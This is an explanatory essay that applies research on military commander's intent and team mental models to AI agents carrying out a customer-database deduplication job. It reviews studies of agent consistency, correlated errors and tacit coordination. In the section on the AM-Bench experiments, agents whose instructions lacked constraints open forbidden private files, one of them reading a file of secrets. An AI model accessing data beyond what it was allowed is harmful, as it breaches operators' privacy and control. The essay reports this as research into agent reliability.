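The company commanders who matched their commander's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and acknowledged that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the intent statement. But the officers who went back to it may have been better tacticians, so this doesn't show that rereading it would have helped the others.

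One of the unsuccessful officers wanted to move his unit when there wasn't time, so the enemy would have caught it on the flank. A few wouldn't act until they had more information. Others had information about enemy units but didn't take it into account, and some stuck to their assigned mission while an event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield put the whole battalion's aim at risk. In some cases the two levels of command defined doctrinal terms differently. An officer who defines "delay" differently from the commander can follow the order carefully and still do the wrong thing, as can an agent that defines "duplicate" differently from the operator.

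Woods had seen a similar pair of failings in nuclear power plants, in work with O'Brien and Hanes in 1987. Some staff kept following a rule after circumstances had changed, while others departed from the rules without knowing enough to do it well. It is hard to write an order that prevents both, because telling subordinates to stick to the plan makes the first failing more likely and telling them to use their judgement makes the second more likely.

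Departing from the plan is often necessary. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with an expert system, a program that recommended steps for solving problems. In 78% of cases, solving the problem correctly meant deviating from the steps laid down beforehand.

### What commanders put in a statement of intent

The statements may be partly to blame. Shattuck and Woods distinguish between describing a path (the steps to take) and describing a state (the result to reach and the limits within which subordinates may choose their own steps). Army doctrine called for describing a state, but instructors taught officers to include the purpose, the method and the end state, and the battalion commanders often wrote very specific method sections. A described path is useful until something the writer didn't foresee blocks it, and then it doesn't help the subordinate choose another.

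Stewart describes similar habits in 35 intent statements from US Army exercises. Gary Klein, a researcher on decision-making, sorted their contents into seven kinds: the higher-level purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, the key decisions, the constraints, and the "anti-goals", or results to avoid. All but one statement described the desired outcome, but only eight gave the higher-level purpose. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which the rest of the order already covered. (Klein suspected that the missing purposes were partly an artefact of the exercises, in which nobody played the higher levels of command.)

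Anti-goals were the rarest kind. Another researcher added one kind to the list and asked 76 Australian officers to rate the importance of each, and they rated anti-goals lowest. In a third survey, 103 British service personnel came up with their own kinds, and none was equivalent to anti-goals. The Meridian company's wish that nobody contact a customer is an anti-goal, and an operator could forget to write it down just as people in these studies often overlooked anti-goals.

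### Experiments on the wording of intent

If detailed paths are brittle, commanders might do better to state what they care about. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, tested this with a simulated law-enforcement task. Some intent statements gave the commander's preferences for specific actions, while others gave the values subordinates should use to prioritize actions. To measure agreement, they had people rank the possible courses of action and correlated the rankings. Two identical rankings have a correlation of 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1.

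When missions changed unexpectedly, commanders and subordinates agreed more if the statement had included values. Most of Stewart's objection to the battalion study doesn't apply to the ranking method, because a subordinate who ranks the commander's first choice second still gets most of the credit.

On Meridian, an operator can write both a sentence that prescribes an action, "keep the newest address", and one that gives a value, "we want our letters to reach the customer". Only the value would help an agent that found letters to the newest address had all come back undelivered. But the value would help less than the prescribed action with an ordinary pair of records, because the agent would still have to guess which address is more likely to work.

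Hayne, Troup and Li (2013), in *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, compared two intent statements in a computer game. One contained what they call an "authoritative expression" of the goal, which they expected to fix the goal in players' explicit memory and make their understanding of the task more similar. Teams that received this statement scored significantly better on team process, which is how members work with each other. This is reasonable evidence of better teamwork, but weaker evidence that the teams understood the intent, because members can cooperate smoothly while misunderstanding the goal.

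In *Command Style and Team Performance in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (Clancy, Elliot and colleagues, 2003), teams of a leader and two subordinates fought a simulated forest fire. Teams did markedly better when the leader had to communicate intentions than when the leader had to order specific actions. The subordinates could use what they knew about their own part of the fire, and the leader no longer had to do most of the thinking. Firefighting suits this style because everyone on the team presumably wants the fire out, which leaves little implicit intent to misread. A subordinate who knows the local conditions but misunderstands what the leader wants could do more damage with the extra freedom.

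### Teaching subordinates the unwritten part

Soldiers usually learn a leader's implicit intent slowly, often by making mistakes. Orvis and colleagues tried to speed this up with a folding pocket card that guides a leader through a conversation with subordinates. The leader describes an imaginary situation, changes it with "what if" questions, and discusses the subordinates' reasons as well as their answers. In interviews beforehand, many commanders had tended to ask one "what if" question after another without asking why an answer did or didn't fit their intent.

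The situations needn't be tactical. In one example, a soldier back from leave reports having seen a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar. The comrade's marriage is already in trouble, but he is performing his duties well. What should the soldier do? What if the comrade is about to go on leave himself? The leader's stated intent is "Mission first. People always", and its two halves support different answers here.

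Orvis and colleagues tried the method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams, who talked through such situations for 45 to 75 minutes. Before and after, the researchers measured how closely the subordinates' answers matched the leader's. The answers matched significantly better afterward, and 70% of the soldiers said they had learned something about the leader's intent. Some of the leaders were chosen at random on the day, so their subordinates can't have relied on having known them for a long time.

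The study had no comparison group that spent the hour talking about something else, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the "what if" questions and how much from an hour's conversation or from answering similar questions twice. The researchers also created the measure of matching for this study. Soldiers answered the questionnaire on the same day, so it doesn't show what they would do weeks later, when an order no longer fitted the situation.

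### Shared mental models and how to measure them

Much of the research on teams studies how far members think alike, without starting from a commander. A mental model is a person's working picture of something, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Team members have a shared mental model if their pictures are similar. Lim and Klein (2006) describe the reasoning behind this research, which is that people with similar models can anticipate each other's responses, so they can coordinate when time is short and they have little chance to talk.

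Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of model. A task model covers the job itself, including its procedures and equipment. A team model covers who does what, who knows what and who needs to hear from whom. On Meridian, the task model includes the standard for a duplicate, and the team model includes the reporting agent's need for a list of unmerged pairs. Two agents could agree completely on the task model and know nothing of the team model.

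To measure similarity, researchers often choose a list of concepts and ask each member to rate how closely every pair is related. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four concepts to 190 for 20. Members can instead draw concept maps, placing the concepts on a page and connecting those they think belong together. Maps take longer to compare but can show how two concepts are connected, for example that one must happen before the other.

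Researchers can also turn ratings into a network of links. One widely used procedure, Pathfinder, drops the direct link between two concepts if a chain through other concepts connects them by closer links. A simpler way, good enough for an example, is to draw a link wherever the rating is 4 or 5. Suppose the company and two agents rate four Meridian concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (closely related):

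| Pair of concepts | Company | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging and legal hold | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Merging and backup | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Merging and customer contact | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Legal hold and backup | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Legal hold and customer contact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Backup and customer contact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Agent A's network links merging to backup and legal hold to backup. Agent B's has the same two links and a third, between merging and customer contact, so their similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. The company's network has three links. It shares one with A's, out of four that appear in either network, for a similarity of 0.25. It shares two with B's, also out of four, for a similarity of 0.50.

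The two agents are more like each other than like the company. Both missed the connection between merging and legal holds, and both seem to think a legal hold mainly concerns the backup.

If we correlate the columns of ratings instead, A and B are still closest to each other, at 0.74. But the company is now closer to A (0.51) than to B (0.18), which reverses the earlier order. B made the same mistakes as A but gave more extreme ratings, a 1 and a 5 where A gave a 2 and a 4. This difference affects the correlation but not the link count. A researcher could defend either method.

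This makes it harder to combine results from different studies. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in a meta-analysis of how best to measure shared mental models, call measurement the "thorn in the side" of the field. They say that studies of many kinds of task have consistently found that similar thinking is important to team success. That supports the general idea, but any average effect across such studies depends partly on how the researchers measured similarity.

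Relatedness ratings can also match when intentions are opposite, a weakness that matters more for intent than for teamwork. The company rated merging and customer contact as closely related because it wants to make sure that merging doesn't lead to customer contact. Agent B may have given the same rating because it plans to write to every customer with a duplicate record. A concept map with labelled links would show the difference, as would a ranking of possible actions like the one Winner and colleagues used.

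### Whether similar models help

Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000), in *The Influence Of Shared Mental Models On Team Process And Performance*, measured mental models of the task and of the team separately. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions together in a combat simulator on a personal computer. Working alone, each student rated pairs of concepts, and the researchers used a network-based algorithm to measure how similar the two partners' models were. Partners with more similar models of either kind went on to work together better and perform better.

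Team process fully mediated the link between similarity and performance, meaning that once Mathieu and colleagues accounted for how the partners worked together, similarity had no separate connection with how well a pair did. If similar thinking helps because partners coordinate better, it may do little for three agents that each work on a separate copy of Meridian and cannot communicate. It should matter more when one agent finds the duplicates and another merges them.

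The experiment measured the students' models but didn't assign them, so it doesn't show why some pairs' models were more alike. Those pairs may have been more able students, who understood the simulator better and also flew better in it. Results from pairs of students in a flight simulator also may not apply to a battalion.

### Similarity and accuracy

Measures of similarity compare team members with each other, while measures of accuracy compare each member with something outside the team, such as an expert's model or the facts. For an order, the natural standard is the person who gave it, so Orvis and colleagues call a subordinate's model accurate if it closely resembles the leader's. In the terms used for agents, similarity corresponds to agreement, and accuracy corresponds to match with the operator.

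Subordinates' agreement with their leader limits how much they can disagree with each other, but the limit is strong only when they match the leader closely. Suppose two subordinates rank the same courses of action, and each ranking has a correlation of *r* with the leader's. Their rankings must then correlate with each other by at least 2*r*² − 1. If *r* is 0.9, that minimum is 0.62, so the subordinates can't differ greatly. If *r* is 0.7, the minimum is −0.02, so they may not agree with each other at all, even though each follows the leader fairly well. Agreement between subordinates, however high, doesn't guarantee any agreement with the leader, as with the three agents that all kept the oldest address.

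The finding by Mathieu and colleagues is about similarity, while the battalion study and the experiments by Winner and by Orvis are about accuracy, measured against the leader. Shattuck and Woods didn't report whether company commanders in the same battalion tended to make the same mistakes. The comparison would have been difficult, because each company had its own part of the plan and the right decision for one might be wrong for another. So the 34% figure doesn't show how often several people with the same order agree with each other.

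*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to measure accuracy without having anyone judge a decision. People read statements about the situation and mark each one true or false. The researchers then calculate separately how well each person tells true statements from false ones and how readily that person answers "true". Someone who accepts 90% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones scores higher on the true statements than someone who accepts 70% and 20%, but the second person is much better at telling them apart. The standard measure of this ability, *d*′, converts each percentage to a position on the normal curve and subtracts the position for false statements from the position for true ones. This gives 0.44 for the first person and 1.37 for the second.

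They used the method in a simulated coalition headquarters, staffed mostly by Singaporean soldiers, to compare a limited set of communication tools with a fuller one. The comparison is seriously flawed because about 67% of the group with limited tools had served in peacekeeping or similar operations, against 18% of those in the other group who answered the question. A difference in understanding could easily come from experience. The method could still be useful with agents. An operator might ask them whether the company wants a backup kept and whether it wants customers told about the merger. An agent that says yes to both would get no credit for the first answer.

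### What the officers knew before they read the order

People in all these experiments get a short written instruction, but it is a small part of what they have to go on. The company commanders already had years of training in tactics, so when one of them made a good decision, we can't tell how much of it came from the battalion commander's statement and how much any competent officer would have done without it. To find out, Shattuck and Woods would have needed a group that received the order without the statement, and they didn't have one.

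Even professional training doesn't teach everyone the same priorities. Stewart cites a survey that asked 30 British and 30 American officers whether the assigned task, its stated purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. Over 80% of the British officers chose the intent and none chose the task. Only 40% of the Americans chose the intent, and about 30% chose the task. A British and an American officer given the same order might therefore prioritize different parts of it, each doing what their own army regarded as normal.

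A general with long experience of multinational forces told British researchers that commanding by intent is likely to cause chaos among people who don't understand it or are uneasy with it. He said coalitions generally end up using detailed orders instead. An operator who knows that three agents have never seen the firm's habits might reasonably write a longer directive too. But the American battalion commanders had also written detailed methods, which were of little use to a company commander whose route was blocked.

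## Repeated runs of the same instruction

Shattuck and Woods couldn't test one officer repeatedly with the same order, because he would remember the earlier trials. Researchers can repeat a test on an AI agent by starting a new instance each time with the same text in its context. If the instances run separately, researchers can compare their decisions to see how much they agree without influencing one another. On Meridian, separate runs correspond to the wasteful arrangement with three copies of the database.

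Instances with identical contexts can still act differently. A language model produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the most likely piece, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change a choice. One changed word in a search may bring back different results, so the agent reads different text from then on.

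### Same tools, different arguments

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and sending her a message. The agents had ten simulated tools, including ones for searching email, reading a calendar and doing sums. Each tool always gave the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs.

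An agent calls a tool by naming it and supplying its arguments, such as the recipient and text of a message. Yagubyan compares the tool names and the arguments separately.

*Tool sequence similarity* compares the tool names in order. For two runs, it takes the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tools into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if one run looks up a contact and sends an email, and another also checks the calendar between those steps, one insertion turns the first list into the second. The longer list has three tools, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The score for a task is the average over every pair of runs.

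*Argument consistency* compares the details at each step. It is the number of arguments that two runs share, divided by the number of distinct arguments across both. If both runs send an email to the same address under the same subject but word the message differently, they share two of four distinct arguments, for a score of 0.5.

The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87), but the arguments they gave those tools varied more (argument consistency averaged 0.69). Their closing messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

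Yagubyan also scored every run for correctness. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where a model's tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time elsewhere. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness, so Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. It probably was in these tasks, since searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same person.

On Meridian, the agents could differ only in the arguments they give their tools. All three might call a tool to find duplicates, then one to merge them, then one to write the report. The address to keep and the list of records to merge would both be arguments of the merging tool. An agent that merges records under legal hold and one that leaves them alone could therefore have a tool sequence similarity of 1.

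When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that an operator could catch most of the variation by comparing only the first two tool calls with those of a reference run. But the tasks were short. Even those classed as hard took only three calls on average, so runs had few later steps at which to diverge. On a job that takes hundreds of calls, two agents could easily start the same way and diverge only when they reach the first record with two addresses.

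### Ambiguous wording

Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, for example "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, tool sequence similarity averaged 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the other tasks, and argument consistency averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72. We would expect this if each instance filled the gaps in an instruction in its own way.

But only four tasks were vague, and they involved different work from the other fifteen, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from vagueness. The vague tasks also had no operator who wanted a particular result. For the one about tomorrow's meetings, the scoring counted any use of the calendar tool as correct. The results therefore show how much instances agreed on a vague request, but not whether they did what an operator wanted.

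A better comparison keeps the task fixed and changes only the wording. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, writing four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 small programming tasks. One requirement is to remove duplicate occurrences from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Another deletes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 5. A Meridian agent that interpreted duplicates the second way would delete every customer who had two records.

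Yang and colleagues found that ambiguity lowered the performance of every model they tested, and that a model given the same ambiguous requirement repeatedly often wrote incompatible programs. The models were good at flagging requirements that might be ambiguous, but they also flagged too many clear ones and often couldn't locate the source of the ambiguity. The study left out ambiguity that arises from implied intentions, because it rarely occurs in programs as small as the ones tested. Its evidence therefore covers how agents interpret what an instruction says, but not implied intentions such as the Meridian company's preference for the newest address.

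### Newer measures

Yagubyan's six models came out in 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, but stronger models are not necessarily much more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their overall reliability score also covers things other than consistency, such as how well an agent handles faulty tools and whether its stated confidence is justified, so consistency may have improved more or less than the overall score.

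One of their measures, outcome consistency, can be high whether an agent succeeds or fails. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, it scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds three times in four scores 0.25, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a measure that addresses the problem of comparing tool-call arguments. A language model compares what two runs do at each step and classifies the pair as equivalent (0), contradictory (1) or neither (0.5). Differently worded searches for the same thing count as equivalent, while calls to the same tool count as contradictory if their arguments lead to different outcomes, such as when one agent keeps the old address and another keeps the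 new one.

The measure adds up these disagreements over the whole run, giving less weight to later ones. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and two runs score 0, 0.5 and 1 on their first three steps, the total so far is 0 + 0.45 + 0.81, or 1.26. The measure is recursive because the expected divergence from any step is the disagreement at that step plus the discounted expected divergence from wherever the two runs go next. A neural network can learn to estimate the expected divergence from examples, and can then score an agent partway through a job.

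Abichandani and colleagues used the estimate as a training signal, rewarding models for behaving predictably. On one benchmark, divergence between runs of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.672 to 0.317. On another, which simulates customer service, divergence barely changed (0.873 before training and 0.875 after). Training seems to have reinforced failure in one customer-service task, where the agent's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and its results became less spread out.

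The measure is new, but the tests were small, with eight tasks per benchmark and eight runs of each task, and the models were far smaller than those companies sell for this kind of work. The results are therefore weak evidence of how consistent the strongest agents are now. Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish an agent that reliably succeeds from one that reliably fails.

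### Consistent mistakes

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions that require combining facts from several passages of text. The models could search for a passage, open it, or give an answer. Each model tried each question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 2.3 different sequences of actions on average and Llama 3.1 70B used 4.2, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in between.

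Models were more often correct on questions where they acted more consistently. On questions where a model took at most two different sequences, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% where it took four or more. Difficulty explains some of this, since models tend to answer easy questions correctly and by a short, obvious route. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link weakened but persisted for three of the models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

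Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. An operator who compared only the first two steps would therefore learn much less about the newer models.

On the 36 hardest questions, the link between consistency and correctness reversed for three of the four models. Models answered these questions consistently in 61 cases, and their usual answer was scored wrong in 52 of them. However, about 30% of those 52 answers were right but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". The reversal disappeared under a looser scoring rule, with consistent cases doing better than inconsistent ones for all four models.

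Even after that correction, roughly 36 of the 61 consistent cases have wrong answers. This share is high partly because Mehta classed a question as hard only if the models averaged below 40% on it. But these cases do show that an agent can take nearly the same route to a wrong answer run after run.

A smaller test, on 20 of the questions, separates consistency from correctness more clearly. When Mehta lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from an average of 1.7 different sequences over five runs to one, but its accuracy was 85% at both settings. An operator could also make the Meridian agents more alike by lowering the temperature, but that would not make them more likely to spare the records under legal hold.

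Mehta also tested two ways to use repeated runs. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. They were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, but left about four in ten unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro barely improved, from 72.2% for a single run to 73.4% on the questions where all three runs agreed.

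Checking whether runs agree can catch only the mistakes that an agent makes in some runs but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of the four models, and 61% of its errors were consistent across runs, compared with 25% of Llama's. If this pattern holds for later models, an operator who upgrades will see fewer mistakes, but comparing runs will reveal a smaller share of those that remain. Comparing runs was still more informative than asking a model how confident it was. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, disagreement between runs identified the wrong one 65% to 74% of the time, while the model's confidence rating did so 48% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

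Using models from different developers is at best a partial remedy, because they share many mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

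Voting across models runs into the same trouble. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of them was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%. (Weaker models outvoting better ones may account for some of the shortfall.)

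All these questions have answers that anyone could look up or wait for, so the results don't by themselves show that models also make the same guesses about what an operator wants. Questions with no right answer help to test that.

### Choosing alike without talking

Suppose two people who can't communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100, and win a prize if their numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often succeed, because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to everyone involved a *focal point*. The choice between the lower and the higher customer number on Meridian is the same kind of problem, so agents that can't communicate would do well to choose whichever rule stands out.

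Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that an earlier experiment had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, and each question had a short list of options. In one version participants simply picked an option. In another they guessed what a partner had picked, and in a third they tried to choose the same option as a partner.

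The *coordination index* is the probability that two participants, drawn at random from the group, chose the same option. If *m*₁ of the *n* participants choose the first option, *m*₂ the second and so on, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). Suppose ten agents split 6, 3 and 1. The sum is 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0, or 36, and *n*(*n* − 1) is 90, so the index is 0.4. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. Random choice then scores about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

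A mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models agreed with each other more than people did when they only had to pick an answer, because people followed their own tastes. People agreed with each other more when the task was to guess or to coordinate. On those tasks, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly behind on the Nottingham ones.

Models from one family coordinated better because their choices varied less. When asked to coordinate on the Amsterdam questions, the Llama models scored 2.24 as a group and the Qwen models 1.92, compared with 1.85 for people. An operator who starts three instances of one model can therefore expect a fair amount of agreement on points the instruction leaves open, even if the agents never communicate.

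The models failed mostly on questions where people relied on culture or common sense. When asked to coordinate on one of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When asked about five prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when not asked to coordinate.

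More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose whichever option came first in a list the researchers had shuffled. On Meridian, agents that did this would agree about addresses if the database always returned each customer's records in the same order. If the order varied, they would disagree because of the order alone.

In one result, the models agreed with each other almost perfectly but rarely matched people's choices. The options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were guessing or coordinating mostly chose Florida. When Aharon and colleagues recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. In the version where they simply picked, their agreement score was 4.96 out of a possible 5. Anyone looking only at that score would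 think the models had understood the question perfectly, even though their choice differed from most people's.

The operator is usually a person, so the groups that mix people and models matter more here than the groups of models. Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B and compared the result with people alone. When the task was to coordinate, adding the model lowered the score by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. Telling the model to choose as someone from that city would reduced the loss to 0.09 and 0.49. A Meridian directive could, for example, tell the agents to follow the customs of a British insurance company. That might help with a custom that most such companies share, but not with the preference for the newest address.

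### What agreement can prove

Suppose the operator would accept exactly one answer for each decision. If agent A gives that answer on a fraction *p* of decisions and agent B on a fraction *q*, their misses together cover at most (1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*) of the decisions. On the rest, both match the operator and so agree with each other. They therefore agree on at least *p* + *q* − 1 of the decisions. If A matches on 90% and B on 80%, they agree on at least 70%.

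However, agents can agree fully without any of them matching the operator's intent, as happened with the three agents that all kept the oldest address.

With more agents, how their mistakes overlap matters a great deal. Suppose ten agents each match the operator on 95% of decisions, and that agents that get the same decision wrong make the same mistake.

| How the mistakes fall | All ten match the operator | The ten visibly disagree |
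|---|---|---|
| No two agents miss the same decision | 50% | 50% |
| Mistakes are independent | about 60% | about 40% |
| All ten miss the same decisions | 95% | 0% |

The first row is the worst case for all ten agents matching at once. Each agent misses a different 5% of the decisions, so together they miss half. The second row assumes the misses are independent, which gives 0.95 to the tenth power. In the third, all ten agents miss the same decisions, so they all match as often as a single agent does.

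The bottom row looks best if the operator needs all ten agents to be right together, as when each does one part of a job and the parts must fit. But it is the worst for finding mistakes, because all ten are wrong on one decision in 20 and no disagreement reveals the error. In the top row, only one agent makes each mistake, and the other nine disagree with it. If mistakes are independent, five or more agents would miss the same decision only about six times in 100,000.

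Mehta's results give some idea of where real agents fall between these cases. A single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 81.5% of the time. If mistakes had been independent across runs and questions, three runs would all have been right about 54% of the time and all wrong about 0.6% of the time, so about 99% of unanimous answers would have been right. Only 87.8% were, which means about one unanimous answer in eight was wrong.

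Disagreement is firmer evidence than agreement. If the operator would accept only one answer for each decision, at least one agent is wrong whenever A and B disagree. If they disagree on 20% of decisions, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one agent must be wrong on 10% or more. This doesn't apply to the choice between customer numbers, where the operator would accept more than one answer.

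Agreement between two agents becomes useful evidence that they match the operator's intent once someone who knows that intent has checked one of them. Suppose the company checks agent A's decisions and finds that 95% are what it wanted. If agent B made the same choice as A on 90% of the decisions, B must match the company on at least 85%, because B can be wrong only where A was wrong (5%) or where the two differed (10%). Without the check on A, B could agree with A on 90% of the decisions and still be wrong about all of them.

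## Experiments that leave part of the instruction out

Comparing runs shows whether an agent did what the operator wanted only if someone knows what the operator wanted. To ensure this, researchers can write a complete instruction, remove part of it or make part of it vague, give an agent the altered version, and score the work against the complete one. The missing or vague part represents implicit intent, because the imagined operator still wants it but the agent can't read it.

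### Seven versions of one task

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, did this with 48 tasks, such as counting the lines in a file, setting permissions on a shared directory, and finding times for a meeting with a customer. Each task has one full instruction and six incomplete ones. An incomplete instruction damages one of three kinds of information:

- the goal, meaning the result to produce and what counts as finished;
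- the context, meaning the files, sources and tools to use;
- the constraints, meaning what the agent may do or open, what it must preserve and what needs approval.

For each kind, one version words the information ambiguously, so that several readings are reasonable, and another leaves it out. In the full version of the line-counting task, the agent has to report the number of lines in a particular file. When the goal is ambiguous, it has to give "a suitable summary" of the file. When the goal is missing, the agent learns where the file is and some things it mustn't open, but gets no task.

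Huang and colleagues tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. They ran every combination three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. They didn't test the newer GPT-6 Astra, though they used it to polish the paper's wording.

Each run gets separate scores for completion and compliance, and it succeeds only if it passes both. An agent completes the task if it produces the required output or final state and takes the required steps. It complies if its action log contains nothing the full instruction forbids, even if the agent's own version left out the prohibition. In the directory task, an agent that sets the right permissions but also opens a private user profile fails only on compliance, and one that skips the final validation fails only on completion.

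The required steps make completion a strict measure. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a log report that passed the output checks, but the run failed on completion because the agent hadn't listed its tools first and had called a preview dashboard, two things many operators wouldn't care about.

The first three columns below give percentages of all runs. The last two give percentages of groups, where a group is three runs of one task version by the same model in the same harness.

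| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Success in at least one of three runs | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 23.8 | 3.4 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 34.3 | 7.2 |
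| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 43.3 | 23.5 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the goal or context was incomplete, agents mostly failed by leaving the work unfinished, which an operator would notice, and they rarely broke a limit. When the constraints were missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% with the full text, but compliance fell from 98.7% to 4.7%. None of the 2,880 runs succeeded, yet an operator who checked only whether the agents had finished would have noticed nothing wrong.

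The finished work can even be identical. In one task, a DeepSeek model wrote a report from a website's access logs twelve times, six with the full instruction and six with ambiguous constraints, and all twelve reports were the same to the last byte. In five of those runs, the model had broken a limit on what it could open, and in at least one it had read a security file containing secrets. On Meridian, the company could find a wrongly merged record by inspecting the database, but the database wouldn't show that an agent had read files it shouldn't have read.

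### Whether the agents could have known

The meaning of the zero in the bottom row depends on whether an agent could have worked out the missing limits. The meeting task suggests that it often couldn't. The full version forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions label this material private and unnecessary. The version with constraints missing drops both the prohibition and the warnings. One tool description reads "Open the readiness profile for this task", and the request tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful".

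An agent that opens the profile is following the request. It can't learn that the operator objects until it has read the private contents, and by then the log has recorded a violation. The equivalent in the Meridian case would be a company that doesn't mention legal holds, deletes the legal-hold field from the database, and tells the agents to merge anything that looks like a duplicate.

This is one task out of 48, and others may do less to steer the agent toward breaking a limit. In the directory task, one forbidden tool fetches a "shadow audit packet", and a cautious agent might decide that it can set permissions without one. But every run that completed a task with the constraints missing broke a limit, regardless of model or harness. These agents behave quite differently from one another on the other versions, so the text they shared is the likelier explanation.

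*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classes instructions like this as "new tasks". If "find all users between the ages of 18 and 34" loses its age range, it becomes a clear instruction to find all users, and an agent that does so has correctly carried out a different task. Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened instruction. If every run ended in the same unsuccessful state, a language model judged whether that state satisfied the shortened text. If it did, they discarded the instruction. Many of the AM-Bench versions with constraints missing might have been discarded under this test.

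If so, the zero measures the effect of omitting a limit that the agent had no other way to learn. It is weak evidence about how well agents infer unstated wishes when they have enough information to do so. The experiment is better evidence that writing limits down works, since agents given the full text complied in 98.7% of runs. But the tool descriptions in that version also carried warnings, so we can't tell whether the written request would have been enough without them.

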